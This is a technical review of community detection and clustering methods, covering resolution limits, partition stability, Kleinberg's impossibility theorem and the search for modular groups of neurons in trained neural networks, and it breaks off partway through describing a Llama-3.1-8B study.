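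However, large communities in real networks are rarely cliques. In *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, Lancichinetti and Fortunato considered two 13-node cliques and a larger group of nodes linked at random, with about 100 links per node. A single link connects each pair of groups. The random group contains no communities, but by chance there is always some way to halve it that cuts fewer links than expected, and maximizing modularity with a high enough γ splits it there.

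If the random group has 300 nodes, their formulas imply that γ must be above about 1.2 to keep the cliques apart and below about 0.9 to keep the random group whole, so no value does both. Ordinary modularity, with γ = 1, merges the two cliques and splits the random group. Lancichinetti and Fortunato calculated that a suitable γ exists only if the random group has fewer than about 230 nodes.

They then generated graphs of 10,000 nodes with known communities of 10 to 1,000 nodes. Most links were inside communities, so the communities were easy to tell apart. Yet at every value of γ, wrongly merged or split communities left at least 10% of the nodes misplaced, and often far more. Results were no better on graphs of 50,000 nodes.

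The Constant Potts Model also did badly on the graphs of 10,000 nodes, though it can solve the example of the two cliques and the random group. It does poorly when communities differ in density, as communities of different sizes often do. If each node in a community of 1,000 has about 20 links inside it, the community's density is only 0.02. The density between two communities of ten nodes is also 0.02 if two links connect them. γ would have to be below 0.02 to keep the large community whole and above 0.02 to keep the small ones apart.

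Traag and colleagues had reported excellent results for their model on similar graphs, but the communities in their main tests had only 20 to 100 nodes. When Lancichinetti and Fortunato used a similarly narrow range, they also found that methods with a well-chosen γ did best. The two results are compatible because one γ can work for communities of similar size, but not for sizes that span two orders of magnitude. Lancichinetti and Fortunato suspect that any method that optimises one score over the whole graph will have both biases, and that methods that examine each neighbourhood separately could avoid them more easily.

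### Long communities and the field of view

Infomap, which has no resolution parameter, performed best on those unequal graphs. It looks for the partition that allows the shortest description of a random walk. The description uses short names for nodes and reuses them in different communities, as cities reuse street names. Infomap found the right communities in every case Lancichinetti and Fortunato tried with sizes from 10 to 1,000 nodes, but it fails on graphs of another kind.

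In *Markov dynamics as a zooming lens for multiscale community detection*, Schaub, Delvenne and colleagues (2011) joined five rings of 20 nodes each into a larger ring, with strong links inside the rings and weak links between them. Each ring counts as a community because its nodes affect each other more than they affect the rest of the graph, although most pairs of nodes in a ring share no direct link. Modularity divided the graph into 8 communities and Infomap into 18. Markov Stability found the five rings at Markov times above about 2, and they remained the best partition over a long interval.

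Schaub and colleagues call this upper bound on the communities a method can detect its field-of-view limit. Modularity and Infomap consider only single steps of a random walk, and one step covers very little of a long ring. The distance across a community matters more than the number of nodes in it. In another test, with five communities of 200 nodes, they added random shortcuts inside each community. Modularity found the right communities once the average distance between their farthest nodes fell below 7, and Infomap only once it fell to around 4.

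The European power grid shows the same effect in a real network, since most of its links are short. Modularity divided it into 32 communities and Infomap into 254, many of which cut across its known regions. Markov Stability gave partitions of 25, 15 and 7 communities at successively longer times. The 7 communities largely matched countries or groups of countries, and those in the finer partitions largely matched regional operators. A mechanism in a neural network could have a similar shape if each neuron mainly affects the next one in a chain and the graph's links represent those direct effects.

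Longer walks solve the problem of shape but not of unequal size. Schaub and colleagues acknowledge that a single walk time may not resolve communities that differ greatly in size.

### Inferring the number of groups

The stochastic block model describes a process that could have produced the graph. It assumes that each node belongs to a group and that the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (Peixoto, 2017) explains how to infer the most probable groups from a graph. These groups need not be communities. For example, a group could consist of nodes that rarely link to each other but often link to the same other group.

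To decide how many groups to use, Peixoto applies the minimum description length principle, which is a general way of choosing between explanations of data. The best explanation is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the explanation and whatever details of the data it leaves unexplained. An outcome with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to describe, so one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. For a graph, the total is

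Σ = −log₂ P(graph | groups, link counts) − log₂ P(groups, link counts).

Σ is the description length, not a sum, and the link counts are the numbers of links within and between groups. Adding groups shortens the first part, because the groups constrain where links can be, but lengthens the second. Minimising the total is equivalent to finding the most probable groups under the model's assumptions.

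The trade-off can be seen in a network of 20 nodes that form two separate ten-node cliques, with 90 links among 190 possible pairs. Without groups, a simple code uses about 8 bits to give the number of links and 185 bits to say which pairs are linked, or 193 in total. With two groups, it uses 20 bits to assign the nodes and about 18 bits to give the number of links inside each group and between them. The assignments and counts determine the whole graph, so the total is only 38 bits. If the 90 links were random, describing the groups would add 30 bits and barely shorten the rest of the description, so the shortest description would have no groups.

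This protects against finding communities in noise. In a network of American college football teams, linked if they had played each other, Peixoto found ten groups that closely matched the known conferences. When he placed the same number of links at random, the method returned a single group.

The basic block model also has a resolution limit. Given 64 separate cliques of ten nodes, it grouped them into 32 pairs. Separating the cliques means describing many more link counts, 2,080 for 64 groups compared with 528 for 32, and almost all of the 2,080 are zero. The model assumes in advance that these counts follow no pattern, so nearly every extra count makes the description longer. As a result, the largest number of groups it can find in a graph of N nodes grows only as √N.

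*Hierarchical Block Structures and High-resolution Model Selection in Large Networks* (Peixoto, 2013) addressed this with a nested version. It treats each group as a node in a smaller graph whose links are the counts between groups, and fits another block model to that graph. The process repeats until a single group remains. Patterns among the counts now shorten their description, and the method separates all 64 cliques. It also infers the number of levels, so it can represent groups inside larger groups without a resolution parameter.

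A weaker limit remains. According to *Local network growth* (2026), the largest number of groups now grows as N/log N. For 100,000 nodes, √N is about 316 and N/ln N is about 8,700, though these are rates of growth, not exact maxima. *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014) expresses the improvement as a drop in the size of the smallest group that the method can typically detect, from about √N nodes to about ln N. The same paper found that a nested version of Infomap improves the resolution only if the graph has nested structure. Otherwise, the limit of the version without nesting remains.

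Narrower assumptions can remove more of the resolution limit. The model in Zhang and Peixoto (2020), *Statistical inference of assortative community structures*, allows only groups with denser links inside than between them. It infers the number of groups and, if the graph contains enough statistical evidence for them, doesn't have the kind of resolution limit that affects modularity. But it can't describe groups defined by their links to other groups.

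Block models thus replace the choice of γ with a choice of model. They treat the nodes within a group as interchangeable, apart from their degrees in some versions, so they don't suit a ring of 20 nodes in which each links only to its neighbours. The number of groups they find also depends on how much evidence the graph contains. They may miss a small group if it has too few links to justify the added complexity of describing it separately.

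## How to choose between partitions of different granularity

Sweeping a resolution parameter produces partitions that range from one group containing every node to one group per node. Researchers mostly use two criteria to choose between them. One is *persistence*, which is whether a partition stays the same over a long range of the parameter (a plateau). The other is *stability*, which is whether it returns when the researcher resamples the data or restarts the search. Both can expose partitions that are due to chance, but the length of a plateau depends on how the parameter is scaled, and a partition with the wrong number of groups can still be stable.

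### Plateaus and their axes

In an example graph, 64 nodes form 16 small groups of four, and these form four large groups of 16 nodes. Every pair of nodes within a small group is linked. The density of links is 0.3 between small groups in the same large group and 0.02 between large groups.

The Constant Potts Model merges groups when the density of links between them is above γ, so it finds both levels. The groups of four are the best partition for γ from 0.3 to 1, and the groups of 16 for γ from 0.02 to 0.3. (In a random graph with these average densities, chance differences between groups would blur the limits a little.)

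On a linear axis the fine partition has the longer plateau, 0.70 against 0.28. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the coarse partition has the longer one: ln(0.3/0.02) is about 2.7, and ln(1/0.3) is about 1.2. Other axes give other answers:

| Axis | Plateau of the groups of four | Plateau of the groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| ln γ | 1.2 | 2.7 |
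| 1/γ | 2.3 | 46.7 |
| γ/(1 − γ) | no upper end | 0.41 |

None of these axes is unusual. The 1/γ axis behaves like the walk time in Markov Stability. The last row uses the penalty parameter from *Multiresolution community detection for megascale networks by information-based replica correlations* (Ronhovde and Nussinov, 2008). The score in that paper rewards each link inside a community and subtracts a penalty for each missing one. It ranks partitions exactly as the Constant Potts Model does when the penalty is γ/(1 − γ). The groups of four are cliques with no missing links, so no penalty is high enough to split them and their plateau never ends.

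Changing the axis in this way does not change which partitions appear, their order, or the densities at which one replaces another. Every row therefore gives the same evidence that the graph has two levels, and only the ranking of those levels changes. A researcher who kept just the longest plateau would report a single granularity, and the choice of axis would determine whether it was four or 16 nodes.

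A plateau alone is weak evidence that a partition reflects real structure. Any graph with finitely many nodes has finitely many partitions, so any sweep gives a series of constant stretches, even if the graph has no structure. Someone has to decide which stretches count as long, and Carlsson and Mémoli (2008), in *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg*, accept that this depends on the problem. A researcher can compare the graph with a randomly rewired version by counting how often the best partition of each changes over the same range of γ. This count does not depend on how γ is scaled. If the rewired graph's partition changes many times while the real graph's stays fixed, the plateau is unlikely to be an effect of the scaling.

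The analyst also has to exclude the two trivial partitions by hand, because their plateaus can be infinitely long. All 64 nodes form one group below γ = 0.02, a range that is infinite on a logarithmic axis, and every node is alone above γ = 1, a range that is infinite on a linear axis.

Gao, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic detection of multilevel communities*, object that some researchers call a range a plateau if the number of communities stays the same, without checking that the communities themselves do. In the ring of 30 cliques, modularity's best partition groups adjacent cliques into 15 pairs. There are two ways to do this, so the communities can change while their number stays at 15.

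Gao and colleagues use a stricter procedure, running the search several times at each setting and keeping the setting only if all the highest-scoring results are the same partition. A plateau is then a range of settings that all give that partition. They found length to be an unreliable guide, because some short plateaus matched known structure and others arose by chance, so they report every plateau that passes the test instead of only the longest. Their score also has a second parameter that stretches the useful range of the resolution parameter, which runs from 0 to 1 when the second parameter is 1 and from 9 to 19 when it is 10.

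### Variation of information

Checking whether two partitions are identical is too strict for most real graphs, where a few nodes will move between groups from one run to the next. Researchers therefore need a distance between partitions, and a common choice is the variation of information. For partitions A and B of the same N nodes, it is

V(A, B) = H(A) + H(B) − 2 I(A, B).

H is the entropy of a partition, the average number of bits it takes to state which group a randomly chosen node belongs to:

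H(A) = −Σ (n/N) log₂(n/N),

where the sum runs over the groups and n is the number of nodes in each. I is the mutual information, which measures how much a node's group in A reveals about its group in B:

I(A, B) = Σ (m/N) log₂[mN/(n_A n_B)].

This sum runs over all overlapping pairs of a group from A and a group from B, which contain n_A and n_B nodes and share m nodes. V is the information about each partition that the other leaves out. It is zero if the partitions are identical and never exceeds log₂ N.

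Suppose partition A divides eight nodes into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, and partition B also splits the second group into {5, 6} and {7, 8}. Then H(A) = 1 and H(B) = 1.5. A node's group in B determines its group in A, so the mutual information I is 1 bit and the distance between A and B is V = 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5 bits. A partition into odd and even numbers has no mutual information with A, so its distance from A is 2 bits. The maximum distance for eight nodes is 3 bits, between a single group and eight separate nodes.

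Moving node 4 from the first group of A to the second gives a distance of about 0.86 bits, more than cutting a group in half does. Splitting a group adds less distance because the fine partition still determines the coarse one. Two levels of a hierarchy can therefore be fairly close by this measure. In the 64-node graph, the groups of four and the groups of 16 are 2 bits apart, and the maximum possible distance is 6 bits.

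Ronhovde and Nussinov use this distance to test whether the search finds similar partitions each time it is restarted. At each setting, they run the search several times from different starting orders and average V over all pairs of results. They expect the average to be low at settings where the graph has a well-defined structure, and higher between two such settings, because different runs will mix the competing partitions in different ways.

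Liu and Barahona (2019) combine this test with persistence in *Graph-based data clustering via multiscale community detection*. They ran the Louvain algorithm 500 times at each of many walk times between 1 and 1,000. They then calculated the average distance between partitions from runs at the same walk time, and the distance between the best partitions at different walk times. On artificial data designed to form either three large clusters or nine small ones, both distances were low at two granularities. This is a reasonable check of the method, though the researchers built the two clean levels into the data.

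### When the wrong number of clusters is stable

Most of the theory of stability concerns clustering, which groups data points by the distances between them rather than nodes by their links. The usual example is K-means, an algorithm that places K centres to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. The points nearest to each centre form a cluster, so the analyst sets the granularity by choosing K.

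To choose the number of clusters K by stability, a researcher divides several subsamples of the data into K clusters, averages the distance between the results for each candidate K, and picks the K with the lowest average. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) illustrates the method's appeal with data that form four clusters, two above and two below. Only K = 4 gives the same answer on every sample. With K = 2, some samples lead to a horizontal cut and others to a vertical one, and with K = 5 the algorithm splits a different one of the four clusters each time.

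The symmetry of that example matters. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved in 2006 that stability can have little to do with the right number of clusters. They defined instability as the expected distance between the clusterings of two independent samples, and assumed an algorithm that always finds the best solution for its sample. If the objective has a unique optimum for the data's distribution, instability falls to zero as the samples grow, whether or not the number of clusters is right. If several solutions tie, instability stays above zero.

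If two of three clusters are close together and the third is farther away, the best solution with K = 2 always merges the close pair, so any two large samples give the same result even though K is wrong. If the three clusters form a symmetric triangle, merging any pair is equally good, and two samples will give the same result only about a third of the time. A K that is too large can also be stable if one cluster is so much bigger than the others that splitting it is always the best use of an extra centre.

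Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so an ideal algorithm with enough data would be stable at almost every K. Von Luxburg calls this "distressing", but regards it as mostly an artefact of assuming an ideal algorithm. Real K-means starts from random centres and can get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal. She distinguishes two kinds of instability: *jittering*, in which the boundaries between clusters shift slightly from sample to sample, and *jumping*, in which the algorithm reaches a different solution.

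Jumping is informative when K is too large. With two well-separated clusters on a line and K = 3, an algorithm that starts with at least one centre in each cluster splits one cluster in about half of its runs and the other in the rest. With K = 2, it finds the two clusters. Jittering is also somewhat informative, because if K is too large, a boundary has to run through the dense interior of a cluster, where a small shift changes the membership of many points.

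Neither effect reliably reveals a K that is too small, because the boundaries can still run through the empty space between clusters. Von Luxburg gives an example with three clusters and K = 2. When the clusters had equal weight, K-means nearly always merged the same two. When one cluster held 60% of the points and the others 20% each, it sometimes merged one pair and sometimes another. K was too small by one in both cases, so the difference in stability came from the cluster weights.

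She also limits the positive results to data with around ten clusters, not a hundred. With many clusters, the boundary between any two is a tiny part of the whole, and other influences can outweigh it. She calls the question of whether a data set has 100 or 105 clusters "pretty useless". A neural network with thousands of small mechanisms would be far outside this range.

### Four clusters from two Gaussians

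Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, give an example where resampling leads to the wrong number of clusters. Their data come from two Gaussian distributions and form two elongated clouds of points. K-means with K = 2 separates the clouds almost perfectly, and every larger K cuts through them. But a method that divides the data into halves and compares the results ranked K = 4 first and K = 6 second, and a method based on overlapping subsamples ranked K = 6 first and K = 4 second.

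The failure fits the theory. The data set is large and not symmetric, so each K has a single best solution and the algorithm does not jump between solutions. Resampling a large data set also moves the boundaries very little, even where they run through the densest part of a cloud of points. When Mourer and colleagues instead added random noise to every point, many points crossed the misplaced boundaries, and only K = 2 remained stable.

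Noise does not help detect when K is too small, and it can never rule out K = 1, because putting everything in one cluster gives the same result every time. Giving each point its own cluster is equally repeatable. Mourer and colleagues therefore require not only that a clustering be stable, but also that none of its clusters have a stable division of its own. Their score is the stability of the whole clustering minus the average stability of divisions inside its clusters. Selecting K by this score gave K = 1 on all five artificial data sets without clusters.

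On 73 artificial data sets with known clusters, versions of this score picked the right K for K-means in 48 to 56 cases. The two resampling methods picked it in 45 and 20. An older index, which compares distances within and between clusters and does not use stability, picked the right K in 53. So the second condition makes stability a competitive criterion, but not clearly a better one.

The new condition also favors finer partitions. When clusters are nested, the large ones have stable divisions inside them, so only the smallest count as clusters. The choice of clusters depends on the amount of noise too. Mourer and colleagues remark that the noise sets a distance below which two points count as similar, and so "implicitly defines what a clustering is". They examine a range of noise levels to avoid picking one. This is sensible, but it makes the noise level another resolution parameter,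 with its own plateaus.

### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Restarting a modularity search often gives a different partition with almost the same modularity score, Q. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) explains why. If a graph consists of k groups with about the same total degree and few links between them, merging two groups lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups.

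The number of ways to merge k groups grows exponentially with k. If the groups form a chain, with one link between each group and the next, a partition can cut or keep each of the k − 1 links. This gives 2ᵏ⁻¹ partitions that leave every group whole, or 524,288 for 20 groups. Denser connections between the groups allow even more. Perhaps surprisingly, the best partition is therefore harder to identify when a graph has many clear communities.

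In the ring of 30 five-node cliques, the two ways of pairing neighbouring cliques tie for the highest Q, about 0.8879. Another 225 partitions, which leave two cliques single and pair the rest, score about 0.8871. The two best partitions are 2 bits apart, but each is only 1 bit from the correct partition into single cliques. Different restarts would find different partitions, which here would be a useful warning that pairs are the wrong granularity.

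A small irregularity can remove the tie. If every second link between cliques has a weight of 1.01 instead of 1, pairing the cliques along the heavier links becomes the only best partition, and a perfect search would return the same wrong pairs every time. This is a graph version of the theorem of Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál.

Good and colleagues found the same problem in graphs with nested communities. They generated 256-node graphs with several levels of communities and sampled partitions with high Q. Nearly all of these partitions mixed levels, keeping one branch of the hierarchy whole while dividing another. So if a neural network had nested mechanisms, a single run of a partitioning algorithm could return a mixture that matches none of its levels.

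Good and colleagues also examined a real network, the chemical reactions in the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, with 482 nodes and 1,223 links. The high-scoring partitions would still have been useful as a coarse map if they had differed only in their small communities. To check this, the researchers kept the nine largest communities of each partition and merged the rest into one. The average distance between partitions fell by only 0.05%, compared with 13% for a random graph with the same node degrees, so almost all of the disagreement was about the largest communities.

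Restarts may disagree because a graph has many groups that a search can combine in many ways, so disagreement doesn't prove that the graph lacks structure. Good and colleagues suggest combining the information from many high-scoring partitions instead of trusting one. Nodes that share a community in nearly all of them are better candidates for a real group than the communities in the highest-scoring partition. Good and colleagues expect scores other than modularity to have the same problem. Raising the multiplier γ in modularity reduces the problem somewhat, because it penalizes mergers more, but doesn't remove it.

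### High scores without communities

Random graphs can reach a high Q, and so can perfectly regular ones. Cutting a ring of 10,000 nodes, each linked only to its two neighbours, into m equal arcs gives Q = 1 − m/10,000 − 1/m. Q is highest, at 0.98, for 100 arcs of 100 nodes, even though all places to cut the ring are equivalent. Restarts would show this, since the cuts would fall in different places each time.

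In a sparse random graph, the high score comes from chance links between small groups. Even one link between two such groups is more than the expected number, so merging them raises Q. A search over all partitions therefore groups nodes into communities based on these chance links.

The highest possible Q also tends to rise as a graph gains more nodes and groups. Good and colleagues cite a graph of 118 million web pages for which an earlier search reached a Q of at least 0.984. They warn that such a value may show only that the graph differs from a random graph with the same degrees. They advise against comparing Q between networks, or interpreting it at all, without a null expectation from networks with a similar number of groups.

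Stability needs a null model for the same reason. Von Luxburg shows that the average distance between clusterings rises with the number of clusters, K, even for points spread evenly over a square. Picking the lowest value would therefore favour small K whatever the data. The usual correction is to scramble the data so that any clusters disappear, measure the instability of the scrambled data at the same K, and divide the original instability by that value. She says that nobody had compared the corrections thoroughly, and that in her experience they often make no difference.

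### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

These difficulties might seem to call for a better criterion. A theorem that Kleinberg published in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* in 2002 limits what any criterion can achieve. It concerns methods that take the distances between points and return one partition, and it considers three properties that such a method might have:

- *Scale-invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the partition. Switching from metres to feet should make no difference.
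- *Richness*: for every possible partition of the points, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- *Consistency*: if distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the method returns the same partition as before.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can satisfy scale invariance, consistency and richness together. The proof shows that a scale-invariant and consistent method can never return both a partition and a finer version of it, even for different data, but richness requires that it can.

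To see why, suppose a method sometimes returns a coarse partition and sometimes a finer one that divides its clusters. By consistency, it must return each partition whenever the distances within that partition's clusters are small enough and those between them are large enough. Suppose that, for both partitions, at most 1 is small enough and at least 10 is large enough. If distances are 0.01 within the fine clusters, 1 between fine clusters in the same coarse cluster, and 100 between coarse clusters, the coarse partition meets its conditions, so the method must return it. Multiplying every distance by 10 gives 0.1, 10 and 1,000. The fine partition then meets its conditions, so the method must return that one instead. This contradicts scale-invariance, which requires the same partition both times.

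Any two of the properties are compatible. Kleinberg demonstrates this with single linkage, a procedure that starts with separate points and joins the closest clusters first, measuring the distance between two clusters by their closest points. The properties depend on when it stops:

| When single linkage stops | Property it lacks |
|---|---|
| When k clusters remain | Richness |
| When the next distance exceeds a fixed length | Scale-invariance |
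| When the next distance exceeds a fixed share of the largest distance | Consistency |

Each stopping rule lets the analyst set the granularity. Under the theorem, some data sets can still have a natural granularity. For example, two tight clouds of points far apart have an obvious division, which many methods will find. The contradiction in the proof comes from data with two good levels, where a method that is allowed to return only one partition has to choose between them. This is a reason to doubt that one partition is always the right output, though some granularities may still be better than others.

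Consistency is also the least convincing of the three properties. If the left and right halves of an evenly filled cluster each contract to a tight clump, and no two points move farther apart, a consistent method must still return one cluster, although most people would now see two. Kleinberg proved that K-means lacks consistency even with K fixed, but few of its users would consider that a flaw. His theorem about the three properties concerns points with distances, and in 2009 Good and colleagues considered it an open question whether it extends to graphs.

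### Returning the whole hierarchy

Carlsson and Mémoli drop the requirement that a method return one partition. In their framework, a method returns a partition for every distance r, and the partitions never become finer as r grows. Multiplying all the distances by 10 then stretches the hierarchy along the r axis but leaves its partitions unchanged. In the example from Kleinberg's proof, single linkage returns the fine clusters for r from 0.01 to 1 and the coarse ones for r from 1 to 100, and after the multiplication these ranges become 0.1 to 10 and 10 to 1,000. The contradiction no longer arises because the method returns both partitions in each case.

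They replace consistency with a broader condition. When a map from one data set to another never increases the distance between two points, any two points that share a cluster at distance r in the first data set must have images that share a cluster at r in the second. They also require that, in a data set of only two points, the points merge exactly when r reaches the distance between them, and that in any data set no points merge while r is below the smallest distance between points.

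Carlsson and Mémoli proved that only single linkage without a stopping rule satisfies these conditions. This method puts two points in the same cluster at r if a chain of points connects them in steps of at most r. Their later paper, *Classifying Clustering Schemes* (2010), describes the result as a variant of Kleinberg's theorem in which slightly different properties lead to existence and uniqueness instead of impossibility.

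Complete linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest points, fails the main condition because moving two points closer together can separate points that shared a cluster. Let A and C be 3 apart, B and C 4 apart, and A and B 5 apart. At r = 3.5, A and C share a cluster. If A and B move to within 2 of each other and the other distances stay the same, A joins B, and C is left in a separate cluster.

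The uniqueness applies to the method and depends on accepting its conditions. The drawback of accepting them is that single linkage joins two dense clouds as soon as a thin line of closely spaced points connects them. Carlsson and Mémoli showed that other methods become possible if the condition covers only maps that keep distinct points distinct. One of these splits any cluster smaller than a minimum size, which the analyst sets, into separate points.

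The theorem also doesn't determine which level of the hierarchy to use. Carlsson and Mémoli let users choose a level or study the whole hierarchy, and suggest treating a long range of r over which the clusters stay the same as a sign of real structure. In the example, the fine clusters last for 0.99 units of r and the coarse ones for 99, but the two ranges are equally long on a logarithmic axis.

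Single linkage also returns a hierarchy for data without distinct levels. If points lie on a line with gaps of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and so on, they stay separate until r reaches 1.00. After that they merge one at a time, and each partition lasts only while r increases by 0.01, until all the points are in one cluster. A hierarchy in the output is therefore not evidence that the data has nested levels. That evidence has to come from comparing how much r increases between merges with what a suitable null model would produce.

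## Communities of neurons in trained networks

Researchers can turn a trained network into a graph by linking neurons based on the weights between them, whether they are active on the same inputs, or whether they affect the same outputs. These links can give different communities in the same network, so the choice of link matters even before the analyst sets a resolution parameter. The most extensive search so far used links based on shared effects on outputs. It found thousands of small groups of neurons that pass causal tests, but no single resolution was enough to find them all.

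### Links from inputs and links from outputs

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested how much the communities found depend on the measure used to link neurons. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They then grouped the 64 neurons in each hidden layer by maximising modularity, using eight measures of how similar two neurons are.

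Half of the measures are *upstream*, meaning that they compare how neurons respond to inputs. One example is the covariance of two neurons' activations,

S(i, j) = |mean of (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)|,

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, h̄ᵢ is its average, and the mean runs over the inputs. The other half are *downstream*, meaning that they compare how neurons affect the output. One example is

S(i, j) = |mean of Σ (∂y/∂hᵢ)(∂y/∂hⱼ)|,

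where the sum runs over the network's ten outputs, one per digit, and ∂y/∂hᵢ is the rate at which output y changes with neuron i's activation.

Clusters from different upstream measures mostly agreed with each other, as did those from different downstream measures. But upstream clusters agreed little with downstream clusters. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to give similar results. The disagreement already existed in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

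Grouping neurons by their upstream links can produce different communities from grouping them by their downstream links. Suppose neurons A and B respond to loops, and C and D respond to straight strokes. A and C raise the output for "9", while B and D lower the output for "3". Upstream links give the groups {A, B} and {C, D}, and downstream links give {A, C} and {B, D}. The variation of information between these partitions is 2 bits, the maximum for four nodes, yet both describe the network correctly. A claim that a network divides naturally into communities is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of link.

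### Clusters in the weights

Links based on weights require no data, because the weights are the same for every input. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, linked neurons in adjacent layers by the absolute value of the weight between them. They scored partitions by the normalised cut,

n-cut = Σ c/d,

where the sum runs over the clusters, c is the total weight of the links that leave a cluster, and d is the total degree of its neurons. A low value means that most links stay inside clusters. For the two triangles joined by one link, the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. If the same links were rejoined at random, the expected value for k clusters would be k − 1, which is 1 for two clusters and 11 for twelve.

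Some clustering is possible in any network whose weights are unequal, so Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with at least 50 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps the distribution of weights but destroys their arrangement. They divided every network into 12 clusters using a spectral clustering algorithm, which finds partitions with an approximately minimal n-cut.

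The results varied with the type of network and the training method. The table shows averages for pruned networks, in which the researchers removed the smallest 90% of the weights during training. They also trained some of these networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs.

| Network and dataset | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
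|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, CIFAR-10, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Filan and colleagues also examined six well-known image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, but was only about 1% to 7% below their average.

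An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four clusters and 320 shuffles. Among networks trained without dropout, seven of ten on MNIST, all ten on Fashion-MNIST, but only one of ten on CIFAR-10 had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks had a higher n-cut than all their copies.

These clusters are statistically real but far from separate. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's link weight that leaves it. For the pruned MNIST networks without dropout, that share is 8.88/12, or 74%. If the clusters had equal total degree, modularity would be about 0.18, well below the usual cut-off of about 0.3. The 2020 paper describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

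The shuffled baseline shows whether a network is clustered, but not how many clusters it has. The researchers fixed that number in advance, choosing four in the 2020 paper partly to save computation. They later repeated the tests on fully connected networks with other numbers of clusters. For MNIST networks trained with dropout, the n-cut was about 10% below the shuffled average with 4, 7, 10 or 12 clusters. With two clusters, no network was significantly more clustered than its shuffles. So a two-way split is too coarse, but these results don't favour any particular number from 4 to 12.

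There is some evidence that the clusters come from what a network learns. Networks that memorised random labels for random images were more clustered than their shuffled copies, while networks that failed to learn such labels were not. In another test, networks had to add the class numbers of two images shown side by side, which encourages them to process the halves separately. With digits, the n-cut was 8% below the shuffled average, compared with 1% when both halves always showed the same digit. But with clothing, the difference was small (4.5% and 4%).

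Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raises modularity, although they had predicted the opposite. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps because a copy can take over when dropout switches a neuron off. A higher modularity score can therefore reflect more redundancy rather than a clearer division of labour.

### Recovering a known hierarchy

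Nobody knows the correct division of an image classifier, so the studies above could not check whether their clusters were the right ones. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, addressed this by training networks on logical functions they had built from known sub-functions. One function has four outputs, of which the first two depend only on the first two inputs and the last two only on the last two inputs. A network that reflects this structure should have weak connections between the parts that compute each pair of outputs.

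Patil and colleagues measured the strength of the connection between each input and output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path between them and summing the products. They trained nine networks of different widths and depths, all of which computed the function perfectly. The three networks with one hidden layer had significantly weaker connections between the halves, but the six deeper networks did not. Since the deeper networks were also correct, the effects along paths between the halves must have cancelled out or been too small to matter. A graph of absolute weights cannot show such cancellation, so it can make a network look less modular than its behaviour is.

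The researchers then removed as many neurons and weights as they could without losing accuracy, retraining after each step. The separation became visible in the pruned networks. To find the modules, they grouped neurons in the same layer that connect to similar later neurons, then merged groups in adjacent layers that share most of their links. They used a variant of modularity to choose the number of groups in each layer. This worked for intermediate numbers of groups but failed when all the neurons in a layer belonged together or each belonged on its own, so they added a separate test for those cases.

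The method worked well on simple structures. For a network that classifies two digits at once, it found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. It worked less well when sub-functions shared many inputs.

The recovered hierarchy also depended on the network's depth. One function had five levels, with two sub-functions feeding a third, which fed two more. The method recovered all of these parts from networks with enough layers, but in shallower ones it found the later sub-functions merged into a single module. In a variant of this task, several hierarchies with the same number of nodes and links compute the same function, and networks of equal depth learned different ones. So even when a task has a clear hierarchical solution, it may not determine which hierarchy a network learns.

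Pruning and retraining change the weights, so the modules found in the pruned network may not exist in the original. The thresholds for finding modules were also set by hand and differed between the logical functions and the digit tasks.

### Neurons that matter to the same predictions

Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B without altering its weights, using downstream links that can join neurons in any two layers. Their procedure had four steps:

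1. For each of about ten million texts, they estimated how much every MLP neuron affected the model's most likely next token. The estimate is |h × ∂ log p/∂h|, where h is the neuron's activation and p is the token's probability. This approximates how much log p would change if the activation were set to zero. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. They counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together in these lists. The weight of a link is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which this count exceeds what the neurons' separate frequencies predict.
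3. They ran the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model at six values of the resolution parameter γ, from 32 to 1,024. They pooled the resulting communities and discarded any with more than 128 neurons.
4. They tested the communities on another ten million texts.

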